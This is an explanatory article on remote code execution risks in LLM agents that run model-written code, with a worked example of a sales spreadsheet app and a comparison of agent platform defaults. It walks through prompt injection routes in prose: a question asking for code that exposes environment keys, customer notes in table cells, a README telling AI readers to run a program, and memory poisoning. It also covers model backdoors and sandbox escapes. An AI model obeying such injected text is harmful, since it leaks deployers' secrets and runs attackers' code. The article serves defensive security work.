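# Running model-written code when attackers can reach the model: the security of LLM agents that execute code

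## What happens when an agent runs code that a model wrote?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. According to *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), the model uses probabilities learned during training to predict which character or word is likely to come next. The output may be an English sentence, a table or a program, but it changes nothing on its own. If a model writes a command to delete a file, the file remains until a person or program runs the command.

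An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The software adds the result of each action to the conversation, and the model then uses the whole conversation so far to either request another action or finish. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. People have used the word for much else, including replacements for human staff. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter before he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

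The software half of an agent is the *agent platform*, the framework or product that supplies the loop, the prompts and the tools. LangChain and LlamaIndex are two widely used frameworks. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that most research on agent safety has examined agents' inputs and outputs and assumed that the code between them is correct. The platform runs on a *host*, a machine with files, keys and network access. *Model-written code* is any program text, shell command or database query that a model produces and software then runs. The platform's tools may include an *execution tool*, which passes model-written code to an interpreter (a program that runs code, such as Python, directly from its text) or to a shell (a program that runs typed commands).

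An execution tool can be very small. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) traces one from end to end, a calculator in a platform named LoLLMs. The platform's system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, lists the calculator, describes when to use it and gives the format for requesting it, a marked block that holds the function's name and parameters. When the user asks for a sum, the model writes such a block into its reply. The model only produces this text and runs nothing itself. Ordinary Python code searches the reply for blocks, looks up the name in a list of available functions and calls the function it finds. That function passes the expression, as a string, to Python's `eval`, which runs the string as code. The answer then goes back to the model, which words the reply.

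### Why designers let models run code

Models are unreliable at exact calculation, which programs do very well. Alt and colleagues rate language models as useful in mathematics only "to a limited extent". Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, gives this weakness as a main reason for code execution. The agent turns the user's query into a script, which does the arithmetic instead of the model.

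For *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 51 applications and needed to know which ones ran code and which only displayed a model's plausible guess at the code's output. They set three tasks that a model of the time could hardly do unaided: computing the hash of a random string (a fingerprint that takes many exact steps to work out), decoding an encoded text, and doing a long piece of arithmetic. Twenty of the 51 applications got at least two right, which indicated that they were probably running code.

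Those models were from before 2025, and newer ones calculate better. Predicting digits is still a roundabout way to add up forty thousand figures, when one line of Python does it exactly and gives the same result every time.

An agent that can run code can do calculations, analyse data, edit files and test software. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by the company's AI Red Team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), describes agents that review a bug report, write a fix, test it by running the code, and push the patch. The team explains that so many platforms include a shell because one general tool covers a wide range of routine tasks, so the developer need not build a separate tool for each. However, this also means that the developer has not decided in advance what the tool will do.

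### A question about a sales spreadsheet

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its sales in a spreadsheet, one row per order. The columns hold the date, country, revenue and a free-text note that the customer typed into the order form. The company builds a web application that lets staff ask questions about the data in plain English. An employee types, "Which five countries brought in the most revenue?"

First, her browser sends the question she wrote to the application's server. Her own permissions apply at this step, so she may submit a question and read an answer, but she has no account on the server and cannot open a file there.

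Next, the platform inserts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap in it. Liu and colleagues reproduce part of the template from PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data tables. It includes the number of rows and columns in the table and an instruction to write Python code that answers the question that follows. The wholesaler's template also includes the column names and the first few rows, to show the model what each column holds. The prompt therefore combines a template written by the platform's developers, a question written by the employee, and notes written by customers in the sample rows. At this step, the platform uses its own permissions only to read the spreadsheet and send text to the model.

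The model then returns something like this:

```python
sales.groupby("country")["revenue"].sum().nlargest(5)
```

The model supplied this text, often from another company's servers, and has so far used nobody's permissions on the host.

In the fourth step, the platform extracts the code from the reply and passes it as a string to the Python interpreter on the host. The code now runs with the application's permissions, under the account that the operating system assigns to the server program. That account must be able to read the spreadsheet. It can normally also read the application's source code and its environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a running program. Most of the applications that Liu and colleagues describe keep the secret key for their model provider in these variables. The account also has some network access, since the application must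 reach the model.

In the last step, a simple application puts the result straight on the page. An agent first sends it to the model, which either writes an answer or repeats the loop by writing more code. The employee sees five countries and their totals.

She submitted her request with her own permissions, but by the fourth step it had helped shape a program that ran with the application's permissions. This is harmless as long as the program just adds up revenue. The design is common. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, from November 2025, describes an internal analytics tool at the company that worked the same way. The application sent a question to a model, received Python back through PandasAI, and ran it.

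### When the text asks for different code

An attacker could use the same question box to steal the company's key without any component malfunctioning. Instead of asking about revenue, the attacker asks for code that reads the application's environment variables and returns them as the result. The template wraps this request as it wrapped the employee's. If the model complies, it returns a short, valid piece of Python. The platform passes the code to the interpreter, which runs it under the application's account, and the last step displays the result, including the key, on the attacker's screen.

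The attacker has gained *remote code execution* (RCE), an outsider's ability to run programs of their choice on a machine they do not control. It is among the most serious results of an attack because the attacker is no longer limited to the features the application offers. The person at the question box had permission to ask about sales, but with RCE they can do anything the application's account can do, and sometimes more. Liu and colleagues could gain full administrator rights on the servers of four of the applications they attacked. Two of the applications were already running with those rights, and the other two had settings that let an ordinary account acquire them.

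The attacker uses *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the agent, as above, and indirect if the text is in material that the agent reads. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) separates the two by what the attacker needs. Direct injection requires access to the model's input as a user, while indirect injection requires control of a resource, such as a document or web page, that the system will load while it runs.

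An attacker can also reach the model indirectly, through the spreadsheet. Suppose a customer writes instructions in the notes field of an order form, addressed to any model that may later process the order. The customer has never seen the wholesaler's application and could not log in to it. Some weeks later, the employee asks her honest question about the five countries, and the template copies the first rows of the spreadsheet into the prompt. If the note is in those rows, the model may return code that follows its instructions, perhaps alongside the code the employee wanted. A note further down the sheet can still reach the model later, for instance when a result that contains it goes back to the model on the next turn of the loop. The code runs with the same permissions as before, but its output now appears on the employee's screen, where the customer can't see it, so the code would have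 to send the data out itself or do its damage as it runs.

A model can act on a note in a table cell because, according to NIST, data and instructions do not reach it through separate channels. The template, the question and the notes arrive as one run of text. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Newer models often ignore such notes, but no mechanism in the prompt forces them to.

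Direct injection is a threat when the person prompting the agent doesn't own the machine it runs on. A programmer who tells an agent on her own laptop to run a command gains no power she lacked, but indirect injection can still affect her. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user who asks an agent to find and set up a popular Python project. The project's README contains an instruction for AI readers to download and run a program, and the agent does so on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

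### Two routes to the interpreter

In all of these cases a model stood between the attacker's text and the code that ran, but an attack does not require this. Liu and colleagues define a vulnerable function of a platform as one that takes a user's input *I*, involves a model *M*, and ends by executing some code *C*, where *C* comes either from the model's response to that input, *M*(*I*), or from *I* itself. When *C* comes from *I* itself, the platform passes the input to an interpreter and the model has no part in producing the code that runs.

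The wholesaler's application would open the second route if it had a field for custom formulas next to the question box and the platform passed the field's contents directly to `eval`. Liu and colleagues found real examples of this route in software versions from 2023. A LangChain function for loading a saved prompt from a file used `eval`, so a doctored file could run code. Langflow, another framework they examined, had a web address for validating code, and a request posted there could run code. Of the 20 flaws in their table, 17 start from a prompt, two from a loaded file and one from a posted request of this kind.

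The route through the model and the route without it require different work from attackers and defenders. Through the model, an attacker can write plain language and needs little technical knowledge, but the attack may fail because the model refuses or the template interferes. With PandasAI, Liu and colleagues found that the long template often drew the model's output away from their much shorter request, which accidentally protected the library until they reworded the request. A defender can't block this route with a list of forbidden requests, because any number of differently worded prompts can produce the same code. The route without a model is a familiar kind of software bug. The attacker has to supply working code, and the same input gives the same result each time. The defender can't fix the bug by using a better-behaved model and has to stop passing that string to the interpreter.

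Removing an agent's execution tool does not always stop attackers from using the model to get code executed. NVIDIA's red team notes that an agent that has no shell but can write files can put commands in a file that another program later executes, such as the file of commands a shell runs whenever it starts.

Execution is *blind* when nothing between the model's text and the interpreter limits what the code may do. Liu and colleagues describe 11 of the 20 flaws in their table as "execute code without checking". These include flaws in LangChain's functions for answering questions about data tables, which closely resemble the wholesaler's application. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes several agent systems in which an interpreter directly executes the code the agent produces.

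Execution is just as blind when the model tends to refuse bad requests, because refusal affects which code gets written but doesn't limit what that code can do. Execution that isn't blind can still be unsafe. The LoLLMs calculator withheld Python's built-in functions from the expression and allowed only mathematical ones, but Reiner got past those limits. PandasAI restricted the keywords and functions that code could use, and Liu and colleagues got past those restrictions too. Where an application has no such limits, as with a wholesaler's application that simply runs what the model returns, the code is bound only by the limits the host already places on the application's account.

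## Why does a model's output become untrusted when attackers can reach the model?

The wholesaler's application runs whatever Python the model returns. In security work, data is *untrusted* if an attacker may have chosen it, and an application should not let untrusted data do anything the attacker should not be allowed to do. The argument for treating a model's output as untrusted is as follows.

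1. Text that an attacker chose enters the model's *context*, the whole run of text from which the model produces its reply.
2. Nothing enforces a boundary in that context between instructions and data.
3. The attacker can therefore influence what the model writes.
4. The platform runs what the model writes, using the platform's own permissions.
5. The attacker can therefore influence a program that runs with permissions the attacker does not have.

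Lines 3 and 5 are inferences. The others are claims of fact, and any of them could be false of a particular application.

### Whose text is in the context

A developer can find out whether an attacker's text can enter the context by listing every source that feeds the prompt and checking who can write to each one. One source that strangers can write to, such as the notes column in the wholesaler's spreadsheet, is enough to let an attacker's text in.

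More people can often reach the model than the developer expects. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* lists broad write access to these stores as a weakness that NVIDIA's testers commonly see. If the store takes in a user's email, anyone who sends her a message may get text into one of her later prompts. The testers concede that this is hard to fix, because many users want a summary of the day's email.

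Attackers can also reach a model through the agent's memory. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) construct a case in which an attacker makes a user's logged-in browser send a forged request that writes to the agent's stored memory. Nobody has typed a malicious prompt, but the agent may retrieve the planted text weeks later. They also recount work published in 2023 in which Pedro and colleagues, using the models of that time, documented an attack on a database chatbot. The attacker added a record to the database that had no effect until a user asked the chatbot for job openings. The record could then make the chatbot answer that there were none.

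### Why a prompt has no parameterised queries

Programmers long ago solved a similar problem in databases, but the same solution doesn't work for prompts. Programs query databases in SQL, which mixes keywords such as SELECT and WHERE with data, as Austria's computer emergency response team explains (CERT.at, 2025). Suppose a web form asks for a country and the program pastes the answer into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change what the query does, because the database receives a single string with nothing to mark which part came from the visitor.

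The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the visitor's text will go:

```sql
SELECT revenue FROM orders WHERE country = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this statement (the table, the column and the condition) before it uses any value for the question mark. It then compares the value with the country column, without parsing the value as SQL. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database looks for a country with that name and finds none. This order of steps protects the database without anyone having to recognise hostile input.

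Software cannot finalize a prompt's instructions before the data arrives, because both arrive together in one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model processes all of them with the same computation. Chat products put markers around the system prompt and the user's turn, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. Alt and colleagues also suggest wrapping user input in random characters or special tags, which can help a model tell the user's instructions from injected ones. However, the markers and tags are further tokens in the same sequence, and the model's response to them is learned in training. They make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but they can't rule it out the way a parameterized query stops a database from running a parameter as SQL.

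A deeper difficulty is that the application needs the data to affect the output. If a customer's note asks for delivery to Norway instead of Denmark, the note should change the answer to a question about deliveries. Unlike a database parser, the model has to judge how a note should and should not affect its reply, based on what the note means and what the employee wanted.

Alt and colleagues illustrate the missing boundary with an invented chatbot whose manufacturer has told it to write only what it is convinced is true. The chatbot refuses to write an article claiming that domestic cats are dogs, but writes it when the user asks again and adds a sentence cancelling all earlier rules. A current model might well refuse both times, but the manufacturer's rule and the user's cancellation would still be text in the same sequence. For the same reason, Alt and colleagues advise against using text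 instructions to control which users may see which documents in a RAG store.

Parameterised queries don't protect an application in which the model writes the SQL itself. A placeholder protects a query from the values inserted into it, which helps only when someone trustworthy wrote the rest of the query. In the chatbot that Pedro and colleagues attacked, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe it, LangChain asked the model to complete a template, extracted the full query from the reply and ran it. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of statement, so a website visitor with no database access of their own could use all of those permissions by asking in ordinary English. Rules in the prompt against deleting or altering data did not reliably stop this.

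Limits set in the database would still have applied. An account that can only read the orders table cannot delete a customer record, whatever query it runs. Liu and colleagues mention tighter database permissions and automatic query rewriting among the defences researchers had proposed for SQL. Designs that restore a boundary for agents likewise enforce it in the software around the model.

### How much influence is enough

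A model's output becomes untrusted once an attacker can influence it, even if the attacker can't dictate it. Models are partly random, so a request that works once may fail the next time. But the attacker doesn't need reliable control, because they can reword a failed request, and one short program that reads a key and sends it away is enough.

The developer may be unable to tell which replies an attacker has influenced. Alt and colleagues note that a model's inner workings are hard to explain and its outputs hard to reproduce, so a user may not realise that an indirect injection shaped a reply. Unless the developer can identify the affected replies and hold back only those, every reply from a context that strangers can write to needs the same caution, including the great majority that no attacker touched.

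An attacker's influence is limited by what the model's reply can make the application do. If the wholesaler's application accepted only the name of a chart type from the model and ignored anything else, a hostile note could at most produce the wrong chart, such as a pie chart where the employee wanted bars. A Python program, however, can do anything the interpreter can do.

So the danger depends on where the reply goes. A *sink* is a function that is dangerous when untrusted data reaches it, such as Python's `eval`. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, covers several sinks in its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. According to the entry, a reply that reaches a system shell or `eval` gives remote code execution, and other replies do harm as file paths, database queries or web content that a browser interprets.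 Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian observe that in such cases the model converts the attacker's plain language into input that triggers an older kind of flaw, and does not usually create the flaw itself.

This description fits Liu and colleagues' definition of a vulnerable function, which is one that ends by running code *C* taken from the model's reply *M*(*I*) or from the input *I* itself. The definition leaves out how often the model refuses and whether the code is isolated, so a function that runs code in a locked-down environment meets it as fully as one that runs code on the bare host. It is therefore a good test of whether a path exists, but it doesn't show how much damage the path allows. It is also too narrow, because *I* stands for the user's input, which doesn't include the customer's note. To cover indirect injection, *I* has to stand for all the text in the context that an outsider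 could have written.

### The confused deputy

When the wholesaler's application runs the attacker's code, it uses only permissions that the company deliberately gave it, but it uses them to do what the attacker wants. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*.

Norm Hardy's textbook example, from 1988, is a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to alter those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write to the directory and no way to check whether the user was allowed to change that file.

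Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the term to the model in some applications that give it tools. In an agent that runs code, the term fits the model and the platform together, since the model produces the request and only the platform holds permissions. Alt and colleagues describe such an agent, a web application for mathematical problems. An attacker's cleverly worded problem could lead it to run code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. According to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling*, treating the model's reply as safe can amount to giving users "indirect access to functions they should not control".

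The usual defense is to run each request with the permissions of the person who made it. This would work well against a dishonest employee who injects a request through the question box, because the code could reach only what she can already reach. It would not work against an injection in the customer's note, because the code would run with the employee's permissions, none of which the customer has. To apply the defense properly, the platform would have to identify which parts of the program came from the question and which from the note, and the model's reply doesn't record this.

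### Trusting an output as far as its worst input

Where nobody can trace the parts of an output to their sources, computer security has an old rule to fall back on. Kenneth Biba, who worked on the security of military computer systems in the 1970s, proposed a *low-water-mark policy*. A process may read anything, but its level of trust then drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. From then on it may alter only things at that level or below. For a model, the rule becomes

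trust(output) ≤ min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …).

Suppose the wholesaler assigns its developers a trust level of 3, its employees 2 and its customers 1. The prompt contains a template at level 3, a question at level 2 and notes at level 1, so the Python that the model returns is at level 1, the lowest of the three. The application should give that code only the permissions it would give a program submitted by a customer.

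A question about revenue by country doesn't require the notes. If the template left that column out, the lowest input would be the employee's question and, by the same calculation, the code would be at level 2. The developer would still have to check the remaining columns. A country that customers pick from a fixed menu is safe to include, but one they type in freely poses the same risk as the notes.

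In an agent, the level can also fall partway through a conversation. Suppose the first program returns a few complete rows, including the notes, and the platform adds them to the context. Every later reply is then at level 1 for as long as those rows remain there. Engineers call data *tainted* if it comes from an untrusted source or a program has computed it from such data. A spreadsheet function can read tainted cells with little risk because they affect its result but not its code, whereas in an agent the tainted result may be the next program.

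The rule marks many harmless outputs as untrustworthy. After an agent has read a few web pages, everything it writes is at the lowest level. An output's level can be raised again only by something outside the model that is itself trusted at the higher level. A programmer who reads the code before it runs can do this, and Alt and colleagues advise reviewing outputs before they reach a shell or a browser. A second model that has read the same notes cannot raise the level, because under the rule its verdict is also at level 1.

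### How security bodies put the principle

OWASP advises developers to "treat the model as any other user, adopting a zero-trust approach". *Zero trust* means designing systems so that no component gets access merely because of its location, so even internal software has to pass a check. The comparison with a user is helpful because developers already know not to run whatever a user types, but it doesn't specify which user they should have in mind. At the wholesaler, the safe comparison is with a customer who couldn't log in at all, though developers might naturally think of the employee, who is logged in and has a right to the data.

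OWASP also recommends validating the model's responses before they reach other functions. This is routine for a file path or a number but far harder for a whole program, because a script that steals a key may use the same operations as one that does the intended task. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP has since given code execution its own entry in a list of risks for AI agents. The entry covers agents that generate or run unsafe code "without proper isolation or review".

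The guide by Alt and colleagues, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published, calls for "clear trust boundaries" between the model, the application, outside resources and added functions such as a code interpreter, though it does not explicitly describe model output as untrusted. It also recommends granting only the permissions needed and suggests that users confirm critical actions, perhaps after seeing the text that triggered them. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by BSI and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, likewise calls for limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions.

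NVIDIA's red team gives the most concrete advice. It tells developers to avoid `eval` and `exec`, especially on code from a model. The application should work out from the reply what the model is requesting and match that to a fixed set of permitted functions. If the application must run new code, it should use an isolated environment. The team adds that guardrails around an `exec` call deep in the code give little assurance, since an attacker can get past them by hiding a command under layers of obfuscation.

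### If the model nearly always resists

The best reason to doubt the argument is that models have become better at ignoring injected instructions. Developers now train them on manipulated inputs to do this. If a model ignores 99 hostile notes out of 100, calling all its output untrusted may seem to disregard the evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who built a small web application, TicketOracle, and ran it with seven different models. In five attack scenarios, they tried to make the application's server send requests to addresses chosen by the attacker. They report that susceptibility varied substantially between models. A company can therefore change its exposure by switching to a cheaper model, even if it leaves its own code unchanged. They did not test attacks that run model-written code, so the result applies to those attacks only by analogy.

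A low success rate looks less reassuring when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 1% is an illustration, not measured on any model. The table also gives results for some lower rates.

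| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is made ten times as resistant, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps when each attempt is slow or exposes the attacker, but it helps less when an attempt takes only one order form or when a program can fill in the forms.

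The 63% figure no longer holds if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose a certain note works every time on 1% of installations and never on the other 99%. Sending it to one installation a hundred times still gives the attacker only a 1% chance of success. At the other extreme, exactly one attempt in every hundred could work, which would make the chance 100%. If we know only that each attempt has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in a hundred could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. An attacker who sends the note once to each of a hundred companies can still expect one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

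Attackers can also raise their success rate by learning from their failures. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing new attacks against them, even when those defences had done well against a fixed set of known attacks. A defender can reduce the number of attempts. Alt and colleagues suggest limiting how many prompts a user may send and temporarily blocking users whose inputs keep triggering the filters. That would slow down someone typing into the question box but do little about notes that arrive from many customer accounts.

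The BSI later published a guide to attacks of this kind. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports the agency's warning that even the leading AI providers struggle to defend against them. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the recommended measures make attacks considerably more expensive but do not guarantee immunity. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier as writing that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

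Isolated environments and resistant models can both fail, but they fail in different ways. An attacker who wants to escape an isolated environment needs a specific defect, which the developers can find and repair. A model's resistance can be defeated by any wording that works, and nobody can list those wordings in advance or show that a round of training has removed them all. Resistance is well worth having because it makes attacks rarer and more difficult, but it is a poor reason to give the model's code access to a key that the company would not hand to a customer.

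### Where the argument does not apply

The argument does not apply if no attacker's text can reach the model. Suppose an analyst asks an agent about measurements she recorded herself, and the agent reads nothing else. Under the low-water-mark rule, the agent's code is as trustworthy as she is, and running it on her own machine gives nobody new power.

She still has reasons to be careful, because the model can be wrong. It may delete a file she needed, or write code with security holes or outdated libraries, as Alt and colleagues warn. They also describe how an attacker can exploit a model's ordinary mistakes without any injection. Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing the same name can publish a malicious package under it. If someone else then installs the package on the model's recommendation, the attacker's code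 ends up on their machine.

An attacker may also have reached the model before anyone prompted it. Alt and colleagues describe how attackers can plant text in training data, or alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) before passing it on. Either attack could make the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Because the output depends on the model as well as its inputs, the model needs a trust level too. A company that downloads a model from a public repository can trust the model's output no more than it trusts the uploader.

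An untrusted output can still be correct and useful, just as text from strangers can be useful to a website. The label concerns how much power the output should get. The wholesaler can run the model's code where it can reach only one copy of the spreadsheet, and the employee can read the five countries that come back. Even displaying an output calls for some care. NVIDIA's testers still find applications that automatically load images from addresses in a model's reply, and such an address can carry private data to the attacker's server. If the application shows the reply as plain text, the reply can at worst mislead the person reading it.

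## What do agent platforms run by default, and who answers for the default?

How much model-written code can do on a host depends largely on settings the application's developer may never have looked at. An agent platform sets defaults for whether the agent can run code, where the code runs, whether a person approves it, and what it can reach over the network. Developers often keep these defaults because the application works without changing them. A single decision by the platform's makers then applies in every application that keeps the default.

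The standard agent in smolagents, a library from the company Hugging Face, acts by writing Python. According to *Agents*, the library's reference page for version 1.26.0, a developer has to supply only a model and a list of tools. Every other setting is optional, including where the Python runs, which defaults to "local", meaning the host.

Suppose the wholesaler's developer wants to put such an agent on a web page. Once she has chosen a model, two lines are enough:

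```python
agent = CodeAgent(tools=[], model=model)
GradioUI(agent).launch()
```

Neither line specifies where code will run or who may use the page. The first line leaves the agent using the local executor. The second opens a chat page, which the `share` setting of `launch` makes public by default. Anyone with the address can then prompt an agent that runs Python on the wholesaler's machine. The executor restricts which packages and built-in functions the Python can use, so this is not an open shell, but the developer chose neither these restrictions nor the public access.

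### Six defaults compared

Other platforms' makers have chosen differently. LangChain has a shell tool that developers can add to an agent. According to the source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *ShellToolMiddleware*, the tool can run commands under three policies: with full access to the host, in the sandbox from OpenAI's Codex, or in a separate Docker container with its own files and processes. Docker's *Shell Tool* documents a similar tool in Docker's own agent software. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a shell that sends every file, network and credential operation through a single checkpoint.

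Some agents run on the user's computer. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, which read and change a programmer's files and run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* explains that each has an automatic mode that skips approval for commands it classifies as safe. *Tool security*, an unofficial guide, covers the rules for shell commands in OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

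| Platform | When it can run code | Where the code runs | Check or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, version 1.26.0 | Always, since its standard agent acts by writing Python | On the host, unless the developer picks a remote executor | Restricted imports and built-in functions; 30-second limit |
| LangChain's shell tool, version 1 | When the developer adds the tool | On the host, in the Codex sandbox or in a Docker container | Depends on the policy |
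| Docker's shell tool, October 2026 | When the agent has the tool | In the user's environment | The user confirms commands, unless the `--yolo` flag is on |
| Strands Shell, October 2026 | When the agent has the shell | In the same process as the developer's code | Only files the developer exposes; no private network addresses |
| Claude Code and Codex, July 2026 | In normal use | On the user's machine | In the automatic modes, the user approves only commands flagged as risky |
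| OpenClaw, 2026 | When its settings allow the shell tool | On the user's computer | Approval rules; lists of allowed and forbidden tools |

Default network access also varies by platform. LangChain recommends its Docker policy for commands from untrusted users. Under that policy, the container has no network access by default, according to the code in Supermodel Tools' *DockerExecutionPolicy*, so a program that read a key there could not send it directly to an outside server. Strands Agents blocks addresses inside private networks by default and attaches a secret to a request only if the address matches the one the secret is for. Docker's shell tool runs in the user's environment, and Docker lists querying outside services among the tool's uses. With smolagents' local executor, any networking package or tool that the developer permits uses the host's connection.

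Docker describes each call to its shell tool as a "fresh, isolated shell session", but this only means that nothing carries over from one call to the next. The command still runs in the user's environment. The Strands Agents documentation is plainer, describing its shell as "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox". Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that smolagents' local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers with untrusted code to a remote one.

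Strands Agents and Hugging Face give nearly the same warnings but have different defaults. A new Strands shell can't reach any files until the developer exposes some. A new agent in smolagents, Hugging Face's library, runs its code in an environment that Hugging Face advises against using for untrusted code.

Users can also misjudge limits they set themselves. According to *Tool security*, if an OpenClaw user writes a list of allowed tools that contains only plugin tools, OpenClaw discards the list without telling them and behaves as if they had set none, so a list meant to permit only two plugins restricts nothing.

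### Flags, warnings and changed defaults

Some platforms leave a dangerous feature off until the developer sets a flag that names the danger. In smolagents, loading an agent that someone else has published fails unless the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Docker's `--yolo` flag similarly lets users skip confirming each command.

Even developers who never open the security page will notice a flag like this, because the application will not do what they want until they set it. The flag also records that somebody made a choice. However, a developer can copy it from a tutorial without thinking, just as she can keep a default, so its presence does not show that she considered the risk.

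Hugging Face has made one such feature safer by default. Its smolagents library can exchange data with a remote executor in Python's pickle format, which packs objects for storage or sending. Opening a pickle can run code hidden inside it, so hostile code in the remote environment might send back a doctored pickle and reach the host it was supposed to be separated from. In version 1.26.0, smolagents uses pickle for this exchange only if the developer turns on a setting that Hugging Face describes as a legacy mode, for use only with environments the developer fully trusts.

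Version 1.26.0 still runs code in the local executor by default, but its warning is blunter than the one in Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial from around version 1.9. The tutorial called the executor safer than ordinary Python and reported no damage in Hugging Face's own use of it. It acknowledged that the executor was not watertight and recommended a remote sandbox to cautious readers. But it also claimed that targeted malicious code would require a tampered model, and that this was unlikely with a well-known model from a trusted provider. This overlooked prompt injection, which requires no tampering with the model.

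LangChain instead moved the riskier code. The early framework had many features that connected a model's output directly to other systems, including functions for querying data tables that resemble the wholesaler's application. In a blog post titled *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental* (CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), LangChain acknowledged that such output could do harm through the model's mistakes or through prompt injection. It announced that it would move these features to a separate package with "experimental" in its name, which developers would have to install to use them. This changed what LangChain was vouching for, but did not make the code any safer to run.

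### A feature to contain or a flaw to fix

Maintainers who call code execution a documented feature have a good argument. Python can delete any file its user has permission to delete, and that isn't treated as a vulnerability in Python. A framework's maintainers cannot know whether it is running on an analyst's laptop, where it reads only her own measurements, or behind a public web page. The deployer, the person or company that puts the application into use, does know, and also issues the credentials and controls the host.

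LangChain's *Security policy* asks deployers to use read-only keys, restrict database access to the necessary tables and consider running the agent in a container. Some deployers also remove default protections. smolagents limits model-written code to importing a short list of packages, and NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents CodeAgent usage* warns that extending this list can open serious vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, which develops smolagents, can hardly be held responsible when a deployer removes that limit.

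Maintainers can also argue that there may be nothing to patch. If an attacker can get any code-running agent to run harmful code, a CVE for one agent describes a weakness they all share rather than a bug in a particular release.

Researchers who call unguarded execution a flaw argue that the platform's makers wrote the line that passes a model's reply to an interpreter, while the deployer may not know that the line exists. The makers can also change it once for everybody. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* recommends an "assume prompt injection" approach, which means designing as if the attacker controls the model's output and therefore everything that follows from it. A default that is safe only while the model resists injection fails this standard as shipped.

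An agent's makers also influence what it reads. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers found an instruction in the system prompt of Cursor, a coding tool, to prefer pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) as a source of information. Strangers can write pull requests on a public project, so a programmer who used Cursor with auto-run on had an agent that sought out strangers' text and could run commands without her approval. Companies could disable auto-run or limit it to listed commands.

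Some vendors reply that the user gave permission. In a personal post, *It's not a bug, it's spec*, Kwon describes an attack in which a prompt injection rewrites a coding tool's configuration file to run code. He reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for their own tools because rewriting the file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon objects that, in practice, users usually give that permission by installing the tool. If he is right, vendors are treating a user who keeps the default as having agreed to it.

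The disagreement over smolagents was about whether its local executor was meant to be a security boundary. In 2025, huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, assigned a CVE to a way of escaping the executor. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* describes the flaw as undermining a "core security boundary" meant to isolate untrusted code. No such boundary exists according to the wording of Hugging Face's current reference page, so the escape violated no security guarantee. But an earlier Hugging Face tutorial had presented the executor as a first layer of security, and a developer who read it could reasonably have taken the executor for a barrier. Version 1.17.0 of smolagents also closed the escape.

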